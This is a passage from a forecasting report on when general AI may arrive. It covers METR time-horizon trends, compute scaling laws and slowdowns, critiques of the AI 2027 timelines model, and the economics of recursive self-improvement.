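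Other forecasts from 2026 still differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, in April and May. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, asks separate questions about a weaker and a stronger form of general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also discusses the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the most recent large one when the report was written. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

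| Forecasters | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
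| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The effect of the threshold is clearest when similar people answer two questions. On Metaculus, the stronger definition adds about four years to the forecast. The gap between the AI researchers' two dates is much larger, partly because full automation also depends on how quickly employers adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same definition can shift answers by another 10 to 15 years.

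Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The definition was the same in both surveys, so the researchers had presumably changed their minds about how fast AI was improving or how far it still had to go.

The Institute's experts expect general AI in 2050, 18 years later than the Metaculus forecasters, who expect it in 2032. If progress continued at seven months per doubling, there would be about 31 doublings in those 18 years, so the experts' threshold would have to be some two billion times higher to explain the gap. The Institute's definition is more demanding, but surely not by that much. Most of the gap must come from the experts expecting slower progress, or expecting some necessary ability to lag far behind the rest.

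Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, has one of the earliest forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying in November that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". According to Alexander, his team had guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to begin serious self-improvement, though the figure on METR's scale might be quite different. If the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in spring 2026, it would reach one working month in mid-2027 and three working months around the end of that year. Kokotajlo's date is therefore close to the one METR's trend gives for his team's threshold. Naam could accept that threshold and still reject the date, because he thinks horizons on real work are much shorter and are growing more slowly.

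Recent evidence from inside Anthropic has strengthened the case for early dates, but outsiders can check little of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about AI risks still expect the most extreme ones to be a few years away.

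## Scaling laws and a slowdown in compute

METR measured its trend while AI developers were multiplying their compute every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anyone who extends METR's trend into the 2030s assumes either that this growth will continue or that something else will make up for a slowdown.

### Equal steps need equal multiples

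A *scaling law* is a measured regularity that links a model's performance to its compute, data and size. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and recorded their *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell as a power of the training compute *C*:

loss = *k* × *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts it by another 11%. A developer that goes from 1 unit of compute to 10 for the first improvement needs 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third.

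The philosopher Toby Ord used the formula to calculate the compute needed for a given accuracy in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. If accuracy is 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed grows with the 20th power of the accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing the exponent. If a new method needs a third of the compute at every level of accuracy, the next halving still takes a millionfold increase. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord said developers could perhaps manage one more halving, but "probably" not another after that.

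A millionfold increase in compute takes 8.6 years if compute grows fivefold a year, and about 15 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. If developers stopped raising their spending and relied on AI chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, it would take about 53 years.

These returns look less bad on other measures. Loss is a logarithmic scale. In the units OpenAI used, a model with a loss of 6 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 400 equally likely options, while a loss of 3 corresponds to 20 options. Ord also accepts that the money a model earns may rise much faster than its accuracy, which would explain why companies keep paying. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests there may be threshold effects, where a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query cannot.

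### Keeping going with one data centre

Suppose each tenfold rise in compute produces one step of progress, and general AI is three steps away. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the three steps take six years.

Now suppose a developer builds one data centre, never expands it, and devotes it to a single endless training run. The run's total compute grows by its starting amount each year, so it reaches ten times that amount after 9 years, a hundred times after 99 and a thousand times after 999. If general AI were ten steps away instead of three, the developer that keeps expanding would need 20 years, while this one would need almost ten billion.

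The developer with one data centre meets Harris's condition, since it keeps going and its model gets better every year. But each step takes ten times as long as the one before, so unless the risk of a permanent stop is tiny, one will very likely happen before the developer reaches general AI. Better algorithms could get it there sooner, but researchers need compute to find them.

### If algorithms also depend on compute

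Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built this dependence into a model of METR's trend in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They started from the assumption that a model's time horizon, *Y*, depends on its training compute, *C*, multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

A method that needs half as much compute for the same result doubles *A*. The speed at which researchers improve *A* depends on *E*, the compute they use for experiments:

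*dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This fraction shrinks, and progress slows, when algorithms improve more than λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. The reverse happens when they improve more slowly than that. The growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute, and the adjustment takes only months at recent rates of growth.

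If developers also split their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, *A* and *C* both grow in proportion to total research compute. Time horizons and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate between 2019 and 2025, which fits the model only if *F* is a power law. The result is:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

If growth in compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year, compute doubles once a year instead of twice, so a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14.

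In this model, a slowdown in compute slows AI progress both by shrinking training runs and by limiting the experiments that improve algorithms. Forecasters often assume instead that algorithms would keep improving if compute stalled. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reached a milder conclusion than the model's: gains in hardware and algorithmic efficiency could keep AI advancing but were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute.

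Human researchers could partly offset a slowdown in compute, since they can find better methods even without more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

### A test on two families of models

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker could check two predictions of the power law. For models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, time horizon plotted against compute should form a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. The slope should also be the same for every family of models.

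Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope accounted for most of the variation within the groups they compared, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

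They estimate a slope of about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon takes less than five times as much compute, while halving the loss of OpenAI's models takes a million times as much. The steep compute requirement Ord describes therefore does not apply to every measure of ability.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families of AI models and some of the flattening remained after the correction. The test also checks only half of their model. All the AI models in a family use the same algorithms, so comparing them cannot show whether algorithmic progress follows experimental compute. That half rests on an economic theory of how people find ideas and on the assumption that compute, not labour, is the bottleneck.

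That assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and speed up progress without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the assumption. If such a loop started, the model would no longer apply.

### Four years' delay, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues projected time horizons using OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

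| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |

The harder milestones come later, so more of the progress towards them has to happen during the period of slow growth. The delays would be longer if the flattening were real. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens, the one-week horizon arrived seven years late instead of two.

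OpenAI has not yet slowed its spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Greg Brockman's testimony that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put annual growth in compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. These figures are too early to confirm or refute a slowdown that starts around 2028, but they can be used to check the amount of spending forecast. The Information's headline gave OpenAI's computing bill as $350 billion. If that is the total up to 2030, spending that kept tripling would exceed it in 2028. OpenAI would therefore have to slow down by then, as projected, or spend far more than it planned in 2025.

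OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply a mild slowdown. The company expects its data centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. In the model, after allowing for more efficient chips, this slowdown would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about eight months.

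The date of 2033 already looks too late for a different reason. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, which leaves 3.4 doublings to a working month. If those doublings took until 2033, they would average about two years each, and compute growth would have to slow much more sharply than OpenAI's plans suggest.

The model also seems to have missed some recent acceleration. In OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, time horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which would imply a doubling time of six months. METR measured 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. (Epoch AI's figure includes the compute that serves customers, so the comparison is rough.)

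One likely explanation is that developers moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning. They can do this only until reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget. Ord estimated in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched that of the first phase of training, and that they had enough compute for another tenfold increase after that. He expected "a bit of slowdown", though not necessarily much. He added that reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks whose results someone can check, so recent benchmark scores overstate progress on other work.

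### Power, chips, money and time

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined four possible limits on the size of training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the minimum time that each training step takes. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 calculations, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. At four- to fivefold growth a year, runs would reach 2 × 10^29 in about four years, so developers are roughly on schedule. Text could run short first. Epoch AI estimated that the available data would support a run of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 calculations, and the lower figure is less than a third of the run it thought feasible.

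Developers have also used up one easy source of growth. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from longer training runs. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, because better chips and methods would have overtaken them by the time they finished. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from almost fivefold a year to roughly threefold, unless developers expanded their clusters even faster.

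Larger clusters take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how the time between planning an AI project and deploying the model rises with the investment:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
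| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once without knowing what it will earn. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, who made these estimates, expect investors to increase spending in stages, perhaps tenfold each time, and to wait for results before continuing. Each stage takes longer than the last, so growth slows even if every stage pays off. They calculate that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The estimate is rough. They give the extra lead time for each tenfold increase as about a year in one place and eight months in another. They also assumed OpenAI was growing 2.2-fold a year, but its spending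 has since grown faster than that. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, so a determined company can build faster than usual.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A shortage of electricity may stop this growth. If the trend up to early 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and nine gigawatts of power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and the money but might not get the electricity.

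Money is less of a worry for a single successful company than for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's plans. The company's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the large cloud companies that build most of the data centres are reaching the limit of what they can pay for out of income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was spending nearly $700 billion that year and still not buying enough compute to meet demand.

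A compute shortage affects research as well as customers. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and running models for users each accounted for about a third of AI's power demand. If users take a larger share, researchers have less compute for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this slows algorithmic progress too.

### When the leading companies run out of room

Leading AI companies have been able to increase their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

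The supply now seems to be growing more slowly than this example assumes. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. If the world's total AI computing capacity also grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would need all of it sometime between mid-2029 and early 2030. They would have to slow down earlier, since other companies want chips too.

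To keep quadrupling its compute beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, more than half of what the world produces today. Josh You, who wrote the analysis, concludes that such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. He does not expect progress to stop, because companies would keep adding chips, the chips would improve, and researchers could still train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

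Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic about the years before then. It argues that investment, compute, data and energy can all continue their exponential trends until 2030, and that a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy are most likely to interrupt these trends. The two analyses are compatible because one covers the years up to 2030 and the other mainly covers what happens after the leading companies run out of room to grow.

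In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if compute growth slowed from fourfold to 2.5-fold, a doubling time of seven months would lengthen to 10.6 months, and one of four months would lengthen to six.

### The trend that broke in 2018

People have predicted the end of a compute boom before. OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" showed that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, or grown almost elevenfold a year. Ryan Carey, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, pointed out that most of this growth came from rising budgets, because the price of compute was falling far more slowly. He calculated that even the largest companies could sustain that growth for only a few more years. His colleague Ben Garfinkel argued that if recent progress had taken that much compute, people should expect less from each further increase.

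Carey was right that the growth would slow. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took about 10^23 calculations to train. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest training run of mid-2020 would have taken about 5 × 10^25, but GPT-3, which came out then, took 3 × 10^23. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, less than half the old rate.

Yet AI kept advancing after the trend broke. In those years, OpenAI went from GPT-2, which could barely write connected paragraphs, to GPT-4. Developers had found a better use for their compute in large language models. So the warnings were accurate about how fast compute would grow, but they were a poor guide to what people would achieve with it.

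### Is the chance of arrival highest now?

Benjamin Todd, among others, has argued that the chance of general AI arriving in any given year is highest while compute and the research workforce are growing fast, and that it falls once they slow down. In 2025 he expected the slowdown to come between about 2028 and 2032. Another tenfold increase in compute would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars and could require 40% of US electricity. The workforce also cannot keep growing as fast as OpenAI's had, from about 300 employees to 3,000 in four years. He thought there was a roughly even chance that AI would be able to do much of the work of AI research before growth slowed, though he said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

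Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI needs between zero and ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, with every point in that range equally likely. Suppose also that developers achieve one tenfold increase a year for four years, and then one every three years.

| Year | Tenfold increases that year | Chance of arrival that year, if it has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 14% |
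| 5 | 1/3 | 6% |
| 10 | 1/3 | 8% |
| 16 | 1/3 | 14% |

When growth in compute slows, the chance that general AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, drops by more than half. It recovers later because this forecaster is certain that ten increases in compute are enough. General AI has a 40% chance of arriving in the first four years, a 50% chance by year 7 and a 90% chance by year 19. Without the slowdown, it would reach 50% by year 5 and 90% by year 9.

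The size of the drop depends on how far growth falls. Todd estimated that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling. His estimate is about right if 50% is the combined growth rate. If each grew by 50%, the advance would take about seven years.

The argument relies on the forecaster having little idea where the threshold is. Someone who was sure it was between five and seven tenfold increases away would give no chance to the first four years in the example and would expect general AI between years 7 and 13, so their yearly chance would be highest after the slowdown. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 requirement would have a similar effect if taken as exact, because about six of its twelve tenfold increases remained in 2026.

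The amount of compute may also matter more than how fast it grows. Suppose general AI needs a new idea, and every large experiment has the same small chance of producing it. The chance in any year then depends on how many experiments researchers run that year. If the chance was 2% at first and compute doubled three times, it would rise to about 15% and stay there when growth stopped. It would fall only if the remaining ideas became harder to find, as they did in chip design, or if companies closed their data centres.

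Forethought gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that general AI could arrive suddenly during what looks like a slow period. Ord notes that people reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so much more efficient ways to learn must exist. If someone discovered one after the boom, they could use it at once in all the data centres the boom had paid for.

The record so far fits neither view neatly. Growth in new computing capacity was fastest in 2023, but time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. This is weak evidence against a close link between growth in the world's compute and the chance that general AI arrives. It is weak because companies need time to install chips and train models on them, and because the leading companies' own compute kept growing about fourfold a year.

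Todd's argument is most persuasive for people who expect progress to come from scaling up present methods and are very unsure how much scaling is needed. Even for them, a slowdown in 2029 might come too late to matter much. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months from 16 hours in spring 2026, it will reach about 8,000 hours, or four working years, by spring 2029. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach only about 570 hours by then. In that case, a slowdown to 2.5-fold growth in compute would delay a time horizon of one working year by about six months, to late 2030. It would delay a threshold a thousand times higher by three and a half years.

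## Can the rate itself change?

A shortage of chips or money would slow AI progress. AI systems could speed it up by doing more of the research, and people could deliberately slow it down. Any of these changes would make today's doubling time an unreliable guide to when general AI will arrive.

### Good's explosion and the missing condition

In 1965, I. J. Good described how AI progress could speed up. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

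A machine that can design a better successor will not necessarily accelerate AI progress, because each improvement may be harder than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability for research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. Let *A* again stand for the quality of AI algorithms, or algorithmic efficiency. In simplified form, with staff and compute held constant,

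*dA*/*dt* = *k* × *A*^*s*

The exponent *s* is the sum of two effects. One is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors this effect is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The other is the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The total decides what happens:

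- If *s* is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, and the acceleration fizzles out.
- If *s* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If *s* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising without any extra staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

For AI progress to speed up, each gain in AI ability must raise research output by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This could happen before AI does all of the research, but full automation wouldn't guarantee it, since improvements could get harder to make faster than the AI researchers get better.

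### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Suppose that *s* is about 1.15 and stays there. Each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24, and the total time for *n* doublings is

*T* = 4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

*T* stays below 40 months however large *n* becomes, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If *s* is about 0.86 instead, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The table applies both patterns to a time horizon that starts at 16 hours, roughly METR's estimate for the best model in spring 2026.

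| Time horizon | Doublings | Each 10% longer | Constant four months | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 15 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| One working year | 7 | 38 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| 1,000 working years | 17 | 161 months | 68 months | 33 months |
| 1 million working years | 27 | 480 months | 108 months | 38 months |

Raising the threshold for general AI from 1,000 working years to a million delays the date by 40 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only about four months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If doublings do speed up this way, people with very different definitions of general AI could still agree on the year it arrives.

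But they would need to know how fast the doublings shrink. The time limit is the length of the first doubling divided by the fraction by which each one shrinks. If the first doubling takes four months, the limit is 80 months at 5% shrinkage and about 27 months at 15%. A handful of models with wide confidence intervals is too little data to distinguish those rates. The model therefore avoids the dispute about the threshold only by relying on a shrinkage rate that is harder to measure.

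When a model predicts that a quantity will become infinite, that is also a sign that it has left out something important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of a population model from 1960. World population had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that continued, it would become infinite in 2026. The model described the past well, but growth slowed, and the world has a little over eight billion people. An accelerating curve may be a good approximation for a few years, but not near the point where it becomes vertical.

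### The curves in AI 2027

*AI 2027* used a curve of this kind to estimate when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecast gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

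In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal worked out the equation, which the forecasters had not written down. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting point, and it gives a complex number for the time horizon in 2030. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, about 36 halvings, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

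The threshold had just as little influence. One forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six weeks, while Eli Lifland thought ten years. Their dates would be more than two years apart if the time horizon doubled every 4.5 months, but they are less than eight months apart on the accelerating curve. The forecasters then added a speed-up for AI's help with research, so even their "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially.

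titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, which had only 11 points at the time. Both had three adjustable parameters and they fitted about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It also paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Correcting these, along with a few other improvements, moved Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters pointed out that 30% is still a lot. They thought a flawed model was better than intuition alone, which they saw as the alternative.

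They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, since the horizon is measured in human working time. To become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do. An AI that can handle a 1,000-year project probably needs to learn little more for a 2,000-year project, while a two-minute task may require a skill that no one-minute task does.

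titotal doubted both arguments. Examples and tutorials are much more plentiful for short tasks than for long ones, which matters for systems that learn from huge amounts of text. And even a human with unlimited time could presumably achieve a great deal, so an AI that matched people at every length would be extraordinarily powerful. The second objection does not refute the argument about infinity, because a sufficiently powerful AI is just what the forecasters had in mind. But the argument shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually. It gives no reason to expect 10% per doubling, or to expect the bend before general AI.

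The time horizon could also accelerate without an intelligence explosion. If long tasks really have more in common, the last few doublings would be easy, and the horizon could rise sharply while research continued at its usual pace. The AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, and to accelerate over time only if AI speeds up research. Acceleration in the index would therefore be better evidence of Good's loop.

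The forecasters' newer model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than their old one, largely because they expected less help from AI before that point. The forecast still depends on the shape of the curve. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter that makes each doubling easier or harder can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

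### How strong the loop was in 2026

AI companies use AI much more in their research than they did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff copied short snippets of code out of a chatbot in 2023 and had agents that edited whole files by 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI cost almost nothing in February and roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

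These figures measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster they make progress. The gains are smaller on measures closer to progress itself. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and METR's central estimate for the company's capability scores was also just short of a doubling. The comparison is loose because the measures cover different people and periods, but progress has clearly not sped up as much as code output has grown.

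Even a real doubling of the pace would not prove that the acceleration could sustain itself, because the companies were adding compute at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues tried to separate the two with a rough calculation:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more research effort has bought about 1% better algorithms. This already allows for ideas getting harder to find.
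2. One extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% better algorithms.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI gave engineers no benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the 15% threshold, AI would have had to make research about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, and total research effort increases by less than engineers' productivity because experiments also need compute.

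This suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is not safe. The first step uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, which give different thresholds if everything else stays the same:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
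| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a return of 9% per point would already meet the threshold. That 9% is an average over all 16 points, so if AI became useful only halfway through, the last eight were worth about 19% each. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than assumed, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold is higher.

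Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calculation very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is a reason not to say an explosion has begun, but it is too uncertain to show that one is far off.

AI's effect on the rate of progress depends as much on which parts of research it can help with as on how much it helps. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but may reach only the low ones. In a METR experiment reported by The Decoder, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which human enthusiasts had already made 33 times faster. With up to $10,000 each, the models made only small contributions. A person needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain and spent much of that time on ideas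 that failed.

A burst of progress can also run out. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also become superb at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improve more slowly at work that is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow kind of acceleration more likely in the near term. For someone whose threshold for general AI includes managing people or using good judgement, it would bring the date forward only if the gains spread to those abilities.

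Ramez Naam's comparison of METR's chart with companies' own work somewhat supports this concern. He sees no explosive growth in OpenAI's record on real research tasks. Redwood Research, by contrast, thinks 50% time horizons are already growing faster than exponentially on software tasks that are easy to check. Both could be right, because they look at different tasks.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a self-improvement loop could run for long. He is willing to assume that machines will approach human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that self-improving machines would then become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would take a very unusual kind of sustained growth. Intelligence that doubled every two years would still need 20 years to grow a thousandfold, so most writers assume faster growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence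 grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, but those left are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues' findings on chips fit this pattern. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher.

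He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. And in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance.

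Thorstad is also unconvinced by Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that large returns will last through many rounds of improvement.

These are good reasons to doubt a sustained explosion, but weaker reasons to doubt a shorter one that ends in general AI. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His bottleneck example permits a tenfold speed-up. At that pace, the seven doublings between a 16-hour horizon and a working year would take less than three months instead of 28. A loop that stops far below Bostrom's superintelligence could still bring general AI years sooner.

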